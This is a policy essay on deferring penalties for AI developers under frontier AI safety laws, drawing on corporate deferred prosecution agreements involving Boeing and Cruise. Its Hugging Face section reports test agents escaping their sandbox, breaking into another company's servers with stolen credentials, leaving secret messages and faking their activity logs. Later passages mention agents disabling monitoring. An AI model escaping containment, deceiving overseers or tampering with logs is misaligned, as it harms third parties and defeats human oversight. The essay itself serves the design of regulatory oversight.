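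Any list like this would tempt lawyers to relabel breaches. The masking guide describes a prosecutor who changes a charge of disobeying a traffic signal to one of having a defective muffler, which the federal rule doesn't cover. A developer accused of a false statement would likewise offer to settle the case as a late report. The attorney general should therefore base eligibility on the evidence of what happened, whatever violation the final agreement names.

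The developer in the March 2027 example would be a borderline case. It reported six days late, but it came forward without being prompted, nobody was hurt, and its lawyers had a legitimate question about the definition. However, its model had deceived the company's monitoring system, and the incident was reportable only because it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Someone who wants to penalise dangerous first breaches could reasonably refuse to defer this developer's penalty.

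## What companies did after their prosecutions were deferred

Federal prosecutors have been deferring cases against large companies since 1994, and the companies' later conduct is the closest evidence of how an AI developer might behave after a deferral. The record is discouraging, but most of it is too crude to show whether the companies would have behaved better without a deal.

### How a deferred prosecution agreement works

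Companies' deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) rest on the Speedy Trial Act of 1974, which Congress did not write with companies in mind. The Act requires a federal trial to begin within 70 days of an indictment, but the clock stops if the prosecutor and the defendant agree in writing, with the court's approval, to defer the case so that the defendant can "demonstrate his good conduct". Congress meant this as a second chance for first-time offenders, juveniles and petty shoplifters, according to Reilly's *Outlawing Corporate Prosecution Deals When People Have Died*.

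Twenty years later, Mary Jo White, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, signed the first agreement with a major company, the brokerage Prudential Securities. Her main reason, quoted in Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime*, was to avoid "crippling collateral consequences to thousands of innocent employees". Companies now get this kind of leniency far more often than people do. Between 2006 and 2018, 18% of the companies that faced federal criminal enforcement received a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, while fewer than 1% of individual defendants got diversion in 2018.

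A DPA usually goes like this:

1. Prosecutors file a criminal charge in court, along with the signed agreement.
2. The company admits to a written statement of facts and promises not to contradict it in public.
3. The company pays a fine and sometimes compensates victims.
4. For two or three years, it cooperates with investigators, improves its compliance programme and must not commit further crimes.
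5. An outside monitor may check its progress, or the company may report on itself.
6. If the company keeps its promises, prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charge.

A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) is nearly the same as a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), but it involves no pending charge and so doesn't need a judge's approval. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) counts eight DPAs and six NPAs in 2025. The law firm, which negotiates these agreements for companies, found that 39% of that year's DPAs, NPAs and published decisions not to prosecute included a monitor or self-reporting, down from 73% in 2020. The Justice Department also ended several monitorships early in 2025.

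A DPA runs in almost the opposite order to an ACD. The man with the $90 jacket admitted nothing and paid nothing before his six months began, whereas a company with a DPA has usually confessed and paid by the time its term starts, or soon afterwards. Prosecutors defer the conviction, and if they decide that the company has broken the agreement, they can use its confession against it at trial.

Deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) are an imperfect test of deferring an AI developer's penalty, because a company that reoffends after a DPA has already paid a fine. That is a bad sign for a scheme that would charge nothing at first. But the company can't get its fine back by behaving well, while a developer could still avoid a deferred penalty. That gives the developer a financial reason to comply, though New York's penalties are small.

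### What a judge can do about a lenient deal

A judge has to approve a DPA, but two federal appeals courts have left judges with little power to refuse. In 2015, a trial judge rejected a DPA for Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company accused of breaking US sanctions, because he thought it too lenient. The federal appeals court in Washington overruled him in 2016, and the one in New York took a similar view in a 2017 case about the bank HSBC. As Reilly reads these rulings, a judge can't reject a DPA solely because it is unjust or against the public interest.

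Some judges resent this. Reilly (2018), in *Sweetheart Deals, Deferred Prosecution, and Making a Mockery*, quotes one who complained at a hearing on a DPA for U.S. Bancorp that he was "obliged to swallow the pill, whether I like it or not". If the bank had pleaded guilty instead, he could have rejected the plea bargain as too lenient.

In the United Kingdom, a DPA takes effect only if a judge declares that it is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. Courts in Canada, France and Singapore can also stop an unjust agreement. Ireland's Law Reform Commission rejected the American model because it would be hard to reconcile with the Irish constitution.

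An ACD is closer to the British system in this respect, because both the judge and the prosecutor must consent. An out-of-court settlement between a developer and New York's attorney general would get less scrutiny than any of these.

### Counting the companies that came back

Prosecutors have long defended deferred prosecution agreements as effective. Lanny Breuer, who ran the Justice Department's Criminal Division, argued in 2012 that they have in many ways "the same punitive, deterrent, and rehabilitative effect as a guilty plea".

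Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the agreements, tested this belief in 2019. Its researchers searched a registry of corporate prosecutions at Duke University and the University of Virginia for companies that had signed a DPA or NPA and later faced another federal criminal case. They found 38:

- 24 of them received at least one more DPA or NPA;
- 25 pleaded guilty to later crimes;
- 12 faced a new federal case before the earlier agreement had expired;
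- another 9 faced one within eighteen months of its end.

The same 38 companies held 78 of the 535 agreements the department had signed since 1992. If each of the other 457 agreements went to a different company, about 8% of companies with an agreement received more than one.

That rate could be too low. Companies that signed in 2018 had little time to reoffend by 2019, and 81 of the agreements were with Swiss banks, most of them in a one-off programme about tax. The count also leaves out undetected crimes. But the rate could also be too high, because a second case may involve misconduct from before the agreement. If a company signed a DPA over fraud in 2010 and prosecutors charged it in 2012 with paying bribes in 2007, it would count as a repeat offender even if it had behaved perfectly since signing.

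In October 2021, Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said the Justice Department estimated that between 10% and 20% of its significant corporate criminal resolutions involved a company that had already resolved a case with the department. This figure isn't comparable with the 8%, because it is a share of cases and the 8% is the share of companies that returned.

Neither figure shows how companies behave after a conviction, which is the comparison needed to judge deferral. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department had no measures of whether DPAs and NPAs worked.

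Academic researchers face the same problem, because the government doesn't measure the amount of corporate crime. Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin, in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (2021), used indirect measures such as banks' reports of suspicious activity, consumer complaints and tips from whistleblowers. All of these rose over the previous decade, as did repeat offending by public companies. Repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their size. These findings are consistent with lenient treatment encouraging crime, but they don't isolate the effect of a deferral.

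The main obstacle is that large companies are more likely both to get a deal and to get caught again. Of Public Citizen's 38 companies, 36 had appeared on a list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies, and half were banks or other financial firms. A global bank has many thousands of employees who might break the law, and several governments watch them.

Suppose there are 100 huge companies and 100 small ones, all caught once. Over the next ten years, prosecutors will catch 30% of the huge companies and 5% of the small ones in another crime, whatever happened in the first case. They give DPAs to 80 of the huge companies and 20 of the small ones, and convict the rest. Of the 100 companies with DPAs, 25 will be caught again (24 huge and 1 small), compared with 10 of the 100 convicted companies (6 huge and 4 small). Companies with DPAs are therefore caught again two and a half times as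 often, even though the choice between a DPA and a conviction makes no difference in this example.

The agreements can also affect how much crime prosecutors find. Boeing's 2025 agreement, for example, requires it to report any evidence or allegation that its employees defrauded a government agency or an airline. A company that reports a crime under such a clause looks like a failure in the statistics, even though the clause worked as intended. A conviction can also distort the comparison, by putting a company out of business before it can reoffend.

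A convincing study would need something like the two sudden changes in Harris County's use of diversion. Even then, it might have too few companies to measure an effect, since there were only 14 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements in 2025.

Public Citizen's figures on enforcement are more persuasive than its figures on repeat offending. The department had punished a company for breaking its agreement in only seven of the 535 cases, extending the agreement in four and prosecuting in three. It took no such action against any of the 21 companies that faced a new case during the earlier agreement or soon after it. Some of them may not have broken their agreements, if the new case was about conduct from before the agreement. Even so, this record gave companies little reason to fear that prosecutors would revive their cases.

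### Boeing

Boeing is one of the few companies that prosecutors have accused of breaking a DPA. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had changed a part of the flight-control system called MCAS, and the pilots were unfamiliar with the changes. In January 2021, prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS while the agency was deciding what training pilots needed.

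Boeing signed a DPA the same day. It admitted responsibility and agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. The term was three years, and prosecutors didn't require an independent monitor.

Boeing did change while its prosecution was deferred. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) credits it with "considerable steps" to strengthen its compliance programme, such as new procedures and mandatory training on being open with regulators. These steps directly addressed the original offence.

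Boeing's factory instructions require workers to assemble an aircraft in a set order. When they miss a step and go back to it later, the work is harder and defects are more likely. In risk assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing identified several times the risk that this out-of-sequence work could lead it to deliver an unairworthy plane. According to the department, senior executives prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over fixing the problem. The compliance team took no part in the assessments, so nobody asked whether the work might also lead to false records or false statements to the FAA. Boeing signed the agreement containing this account, which is labeled there as the department's view.

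On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. The Edge Malaysia reported that the panel was missing important bolts and that Boeing said nobody had completed the paperwork for removing them. Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement had two days left in its term, as the families' lawyer points out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026).

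Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement gave prosecutors six months after its term ended to look for a breach, and they needed more than four of them. On May 14, 2024, they told the court that Boeing had failed to put in place a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. An adjournment in contemplation of dismissal would probably have lapsed before they found the breach, because New York prosecutors have to apply to restore the case during the term. A regulator that defers an AI developer's penalty should probably allow itself a similar period after the term ends.

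Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but that deal never took effect.

| | DPA, January 2021 | Guilty plea, July 2024 (rejected) | NPA, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | $487.2 million, less the 2021 fine | $487.2 million, less the 2021 fine |
| Money for the families | $500 million | For the judge to decide | A further $444.5 million |
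| Outside oversight | No independent monitor | Independent monitor for three years | Consultant chosen by Boeing, for two years |

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected Boeing's plea agreement in December 2024. According to OPB (2025), he objected that diversity policies could make race a factor in choosing the monitor and that Boeing could veto the choice. A new administration took office the next month, and in May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing. Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* blames O'Connor for the weaker outcome, since the case would otherwise have ended in 2024 with a conviction and a monitor.

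The department defended the NPA as "meaningful accountability" that avoided an uncertain trial, and some of the families supported it. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), O'Connor called the risk of losing at trial "unserious", because Boeing had already confessed to every element of the crime. He also found that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe. He had been able to reject the guilty plea that the more lenient NPA replaced, but the law didn't let him overrule prosecutors who had acted in good faith, so he dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025.

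The families also lost on appeal. They had a legal right to confer with prosecutors, but when a representative contacted the department in February 2020, it told them that Boeing wasn't under criminal investigation. They learned of the DPA only after it was signed. In 2023, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that their challenge was premature. It later held that the challenge was moot because Boeing's breach had ended the DPA (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The families told the court that this ruling would let companies exploit a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

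The Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case in May 2026, and its judgment became final in June, according to the timeline in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* that payments from the $444.5 million fund were about to begin in September. The two-year non-prosecution agreement runs until at least May 2027, and prosecutors can refile the charge if they decide Boeing has broken this agreement too.

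For breaking the DPA, Boeing owed another $243.6 million in fines and $444.5 million for the families, and it had to spend $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. The same $455 million appeared in the plea deal, where it was 75% more than Boeing had already planned to spend on compliance, according to the court filing, so only about $195 million of it was new. Boeing still avoided the conviction that prosecutors had originally deferred.

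The FAA found hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's 737 factory and a supplier's plant between September 2023 and February 2024, which included the last months of the DPA. In one incident, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague who worked on the FAA's behalf to approve a plane that the colleague had decided did not meet the standards. Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine in January 2026 over these and other violations, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business.

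Nobody can tell whether a conviction in 2021 would have made Boeing's factories safer, but the case suggests that a company may fix the failing that got it into trouble and neglect a related one. An AI developer with a deferral for a late incident report could likewise build an excellent reporting system while continuing to skip safety tests. Conditions that covered only reporting would not cover the skipped tests. A broader condition could, but Boeing's duty to "create and foster a culture of ethics" was so vague that prosecutors and the company could easily disagree about whether it had complied.

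### Cruise

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, received a DPA for giving a safety regulator a false report about an accident involving its AI system. This offense was much closer to a violation of the frontier AI laws.

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle ran over her and stopped. Its sensors didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

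Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) by video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. The company's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, even though the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct the report, and another report ten days after the crash left out the dragging again.

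Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. The terms of its DPA appear in the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from November 2024. Cruise accepted responsibility and agreed to:

- pay a $500,000 fine;
- cooperate with government investigations;
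- set up a safety compliance programme;
- report to prosecutors every year on its progress.

If Cruise failed to do any part of this during the three-year term, prosecutors could take the original charge to trial. They said they were lenient because Cruise had investigated internally, made the investigation public, and shared information that the government couldn't otherwise have obtained. The employees responsible for the false report had also left the company.

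Cruise's fine was half of New York's maximum for a developer's first violation, and its other losses were larger. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and authorities suspended its permits within weeks of the crash, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. By the time of the DPA, it had resumed only supervised driving, in Phoenix and Dallas. Even without a DPA, Cruise had a strong reason to regain regulators' trust because it had lost its permits, whereas a frontier developer has no permit to lose.

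Cruise's deferral is also a warning that a company can be found eligible even after one of the breaches with the weakest claim to leniency, a knowingly false statement to a regulator. Prosecutors can be persuaded by what the company does after it gets caught. It is impossible to say whether the conditions would have improved Cruise's conduct, because General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business a month after the agreement.

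### The 2026 policy on companies that come forward

The Justice Department now offers some companies a better outcome than deferral. Its Corporate Enforcement Policy, issued on March 10, 2026, covers all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust cases, according to Covington's *DOJ Issues Department-Wide Criminal Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy* (2026) explains that a company that isn't charged avoids both a criminal penalty and a monitor.

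A company that narrowly misses these conditions can still get a reduced fine, but the discount is smaller than before, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*. All other companies fall into a third tier with less generous terms.

In June 2026, prosecutors declined under the policy to charge the German technology company Bosch. Two of its subsidiaries had sold about $72.4 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without the required US licences, in 109 transactions over four years. The sales continued despite several warnings from outsiders. Bosch reported them while its own investigation was still under way, and it added 66 people to its trade compliance staff.

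Bosch still had to give up its profits from the sales, and the Commerce Department fined it about $36 million for the same conduct, according to Clyde & Co's *DOJ National Security Division issues first declination under new Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The Commerce Department also made Bosch admit to all 109 violations, so there is a detailed public record of what it did even though it has no criminal conviction.

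Bosch earned leniency by what it had done before the decision, which, unlike an ACD, didn't depend on a term of good behaviour afterwards. An AI regulator would find this approach simpler to run than a deferral, and companies would have a clearer reason to report. But the regulator would lose the chance to supervise the company for a year or two, which may be the most useful part of a deferral if the first breach revealed a deeper problem.

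AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes the policy's "broader recidivism analysis", meaning that prosecutors will look more broadly at a company's earlier misconduct when deciding how lenient to be. They can do that only if they can find out about the company's earlier cases, including those that ended without a conviction.

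## Could a regulator tell whether the term was clean?

An ACD doesn't depend on the defendant's honesty. If the man with the $90 jacket steals again and a guard catches him, the police arrest him and the prosecutor can find out. Plenty of shoplifting goes unnoticed, but shops at least have a reason to look for it. When an AI developer skips a promised safety test, the only witnesses are usually its own employees. Sometimes even they don't know what has happened. In July 2026, OpenAI took days to realise that its own AI agents had attacked another company.

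### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks. It ran the models as agents, programs that do tasks with little human direction. The agents worked inside a sandbox, an isolated set of computers whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software.

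KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software-fetching service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. According to OpenAI, they reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test. They broke into its servers, partly with stolen credentials.

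Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets. The agents also left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the news site Mission Local's summary of a report by investigators from METR, an AI research nonprofit.

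Hugging Face spotted the break-in and stopped it without outside help. Only days later did OpenAI work out that its own test was responsible. A less expert victim might not have noticed the attack. Mission Local reports that Reuters later tied OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident nobody had disclosed.

### Why OpenAI didn't have to report it

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force at the time. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. It had killed or injured nobody, and the damage was far less than the law's definition of a catastrophe requires. That left only the fourth kind of critical safety incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The definition excludes deception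 during a test designed to provoke it, and KQED read this exclusion as covering OpenAI's test.

A stricter official could reasonably have decided that the exclusion didn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and faking logs wasn't part of it. The official could then have asked whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents escaping and attacking another company would be fairly good evidence that it did.

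But the official reading is what matters for a deferral. Suppose OpenAI had been serving a deferral that summer, on the sole condition that it report critical safety incidents on time. On the state's reading, its agents could have attacked Hugging Face and its term would still have been clean. New York uses the same definition, so a deferral there could have the same gap.

OpenAI has since asked California to close part of this gap. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That wording would cover the Hugging Face attack, but not an escape in which the agents reached the internet and did nothing there.

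### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two older, broader laws instead of SB 53.

The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The second is public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer.

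He wants the court to:

- order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger;
- impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant;
- make OpenAI return any money or property it obtained improperly;
- take away any profits that came from the violations.

If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. If it instead counted every customer OpenAI misled, the total could be much larger. Even so, the order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

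According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). It allegedly sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

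OpenAI disputes this picture. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). In a statement to the Associated Press, he said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (quoted in Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

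The case has barely begun, and the allegations remain unproven. A week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported only that Bonta had repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter.

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General said that his office had secured concessions from OpenAI ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" as the company restructured. Nine months later, it took a third party to discover that OpenAI's agents had escaped. A regulator that deferred a penalty would be in much the same position unless the conditions of the deferral let it see more of what the company was doing.

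### How much a clean term tells a regulator

Suppose 100 developers have each finished a deferral, and 50 of them have reformed. The reformed developers never break their conditions. Each of the other 50 has a 60% chance of a breach during the term, so on average 30 of them commit one.

If the regulator detects 30% of breaches, it catches nine companies. The other 91 finish with a clean term, and 50 of those have reformed. The chance that a company with a clean term has reformed is therefore 50 out of 91, or about 55%, hardly better than the 50% the regulator started with. In general, if *d* is the share of breaches that the regulator detects, Bayes' rule gives:

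chance of reform after a clean term = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6*d*))

| Share of breaches detected | Unreformed companies caught | Unreformed companies with a clean term | Chance that a company with a clean term has reformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 41 | 55% |
| 90% | 27 | 23 | 68% |
| 100% | 30 | 20 | 71% |

These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rate. If Bonta's figures are right, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of the incidents it knew about. Many of those incidents may not have broken any rule, so that share isn't a detection rate, but it makes 30% seem less pessimistic.

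Even with perfect detection, the regulator reaches only 71%, because 20 of the unreformed companies happen not to breach during the term. A longer term would help with that, but it is a poor substitute for better detection. If each further term carried the same risks, the regulator would need about four consecutive terms at 30% detection to learn as much as from one term at 90%.

The example also assumes that reformed companies never breach the rules. Suppose instead that each has a 20% chance of an accidental breach and always reports it. Ten reformed companies would then have a breach on file, compared with nine unreformed ones that the regulator caught. Only 40 of the 81 companies with a clean term would have reformed, or 49%. A clean term would be very slight evidence against reform, because the reformed companies had reported their own breaches. A regulator should therefore be slow to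 end a deferral over a mistake that the company reported promptly and fixed.

### Conditions that make breaches easier to find

The easiest improvement would be a duty to report near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. A deferral agreement could require the company to report within 72 hours any incident in which an agent leaves its test environment, enters someone else's system without permission or interferes with monitoring. The attorney general could ask for this condition without waiting for the legislature to amend the law.

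Developers can produce such reports. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme for tracking and disclosing misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developers intended, along with six reports on incidents from the previous six months. But in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI sets its own criteria for which examples it will report. During a deferral, the regulator should define what the developer has to report.

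Keeping near-miss reports confidential might need a change in the law. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public records law, according to the text on Counsel Stack, but a near-miss report made under a private agreement might not qualify for the exemption. Companies would be more cautious about what they wrote if a competitor could request a copy.

Near-miss reports still depend on the company noticing the event and reporting it honestly. They would have helped little in the first days of the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI hadn't yet connected the attack to its own test. Victims can help because SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the law only requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports. The office could promise to review every outside report about a company whose penalty is deferred, including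 reports of near misses.

#### Audits and inspections

An outside audit can find breaches that the company missed or concealed. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. California doesn't require them, though an earlier draft of SB 53 would have. That draft delayed the requirement to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The developer in the March 2027 example, whose deferral runs from June 2027 to June 2028, might finish its term before its first Illinois audit was complete, so New York would need to put an audit in the agreement.

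The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can limit what an auditor finds. OpenAI chose to let in researchers from METR and Redwood Research. Mission Local reported that the researchers could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, though OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they also agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A regulator could learn from their report what the agents did, but not much about whether OpenAI had behaved responsibly.

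For a deferral, the regulator should set the auditor's questions and the period under review, and the auditor should report directly to the regulator. The company can pay the auditor, but it shouldn't be able to make the choice of auditor on its own, as Boeing could with its consultant under its 2025 agreement.

Random checks would be more likely to catch repeated failures than isolated ones. Suppose a developer ran 1,000 tests during its term and agents escaped in 20 of them. An auditor who examined 100 tests at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one escape. If agents escaped in only one test, the chance would be 10%. The auditor should therefore also examine the riskiest tests, such as those in which the developer switched off a model's safety filters.

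All of this assumes that the logs are accurate. OpenAI's agents faked some of their logs, and according to Boone, the company reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A deferral should require the developer to send copies of its logs to a separate system that its agents can't alter. A gap or mismatch between the two sets would itself be evidence.

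Inspectors also need a right of access that they can use without litigating a subpoena. The company could agree to produce specified logs within five working days of a request and to let inspectors interview the engineers who ran a test. An unjustified refusal would breach the agreement. The attorney general could prove a refusal much more easily than a hidden safety failure, so this condition would be useful even if inspectors seldom found anything. Regulators would need staff who could interpret the logs, and a company would reasonably want limits on who could see its trade secrets.

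#### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about breaches that no inspector would find, such as an instruction to classify an escape as a software bug. Many AI workers are willing to speak publicly about risk. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development, according to Mission Local. But reporting an employer to the state is a bigger personal risk than signing a letter alongside many others.

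SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A deferral could extend protection to everyone who works on the company's models, including contractors, and give them a direct contact at the regulator. They should also have the right to enforce that protection themselves, since a fired contractor can't rely on the attorney general to sue for him.

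The company would have to tell its staff about the deferral and its conditions, because an engineer can't report a breach of a condition she doesn't know about. This conflicts with the company's wish for privacy. The notice could omit commercially sensitive details, but not the conditions that staff might see the company break.

#### Measuring the term in models

If a company risks a breach mainly when it tests a new model, and it tests none during the term, the regulator can learn almost nothing from its clean record.

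A better term would last at least 12 months and cover at least two new frontier models. The Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so a model should count toward that minimum once its safety assessment is complete, even if the company uses it only internally. If only public releases counted, a company could finish its term without anyone checking its riskiest work.

Companies might try to pass off small updates as new models. The agreement could count only models that need a full assessment under the company's own framework, with the auditor settling any dispute. It should also set a maximum term, perhaps three years, so a company that stops building frontier models doesn't stay on probation forever. The tolling agreement would have to last as long, or the state could lose its right to sue before the term ended.

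Large developers already send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They could help a regulator see when a new model was coming. But they cover risks, so a regulator would still need separate reports of what went wrong.

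The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote makes a similar case for the law in general. It urges California to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents and to strengthen its system for outside assessment. A deferral would be a manageable way to try both, since it would involve one company that had agreed to extra scrutiny.

### Who should decide that the company broke a condition

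The attorney general could decide alone, as federal prosecutors usually do under a deferred prosecution agreement. This would be quick, but the same office would be both accuser and judge. The office might also be too lenient, since the Justice Department has rarely punished companies for breaking their agreements.

An independent reviewer would understand the technology better than most judges. But a reviewer who depends on AI companies for future work may hesitate to accuse one, and a private expert shouldn't have the final say over a public penalty. A court would be the most neutral choice, but also the slowest.

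The auditor should establish the technical facts, such as when an agent escaped and who knew about it. The attorney general should decide whether to allege a breach, and a court should decide whether to revive the penalty. The attorney general should be able to tighten supervision without going to court, because a judge might take months to rule and the company would be testing new models in the meantime.

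| Decision | Who makes it | How strong the evidence must be |
|---|---|---|
| Order an extra audit or inspection | Attorney general | Reasonable suspicion |
| Extend the term by up to six months | Attorney general, and the company can appeal | Substantial evidence of a breach, or of missing information |
| Revive the penalty | Court | A breach is more likely than not |

"More likely than not" is the usual standard in American civil cases, and it suits decisions where a wrongful revival and a missed breach are about equally bad. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, would be too demanding when the company holds most of the evidence and risks a civil penalty, not prison. A standard below "more likely than not" would be unfair at this stage, because a breach can have consequences beyond the loss of leniency, as it does under a New York assurance of discontinuance.

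If the company deleted logs or refused to hand them over without a good reason, the court should be able to infer that the logs would have hurt its case. Otherwise, companies that kept poor records would be harder to catch. The court shouldn't draw that inference from an honest technical failure that the company reported at the time.

The conditions must also be specific enough for a court to apply. "Run the cyber tests in section 4 of the framework before any internal use" is much clearer than "Maintain a strong safety culture", which would invite the kind of dispute that Boeing's vague promises allowed. Skipping a test would break the first condition even if the model turned out to be harmless, but a failed sandbox wouldn't automatically break it.

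### Why silence shouldn't lead to dismissal

New York's default of automatic dismissal protects ordinary defendants from prosecutors who forget about them. It also makes sense for minor offences, because the police and victims have had their own chance to notice if the defendant committed another.

The same default would reward an AI developer for delay. A company that expected an awkward question in the last month of the term could send a partial answer and wait for the deadline to pass. Bonta, who had a public investigation and a team of lawyers, says he still lacked a full account of OpenAI's incidents nearly seven weeks after he served his subpoena.

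The end of the term should instead start a short review:

1. The company files a closing statement, signed by a senior executive, that lists every incident and near miss and explains how it met each condition.
2. The auditor sends a final report to the attorney general.
3. The attorney general has 90 days to agree to dismissal, extend the term or allege a breach.
4. If the attorney general does nothing, the company can ask a court to dismiss the case based on the statement and the audit.

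The fourth step is there because a regulator can abuse silence too. Without it, an understaffed or hostile office could leave a company under threat of the penalty for years. A large developer, unlike many criminal defendants, can afford to file a motion, so it doesn't need automatic dismissal.

Although the company would have to produce evidence, the attorney general would still have to prove any breach. Defence lawyers might object that producing evidence amounts to the company proving its own good behaviour, but the company would have accepted this arrangement in exchange for leniency and could have contested the original accusation instead.

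The closing statement would also give the regulator grounds to reopen the dismissed case if the statement later proved false, provided the agreement allowed this. An executive who left out a serious escape would then risk more than the original penalty, because a false statement about the company's safety could be a new violation.

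## Can the record follow a company that reorganises, is sold or changes its name?

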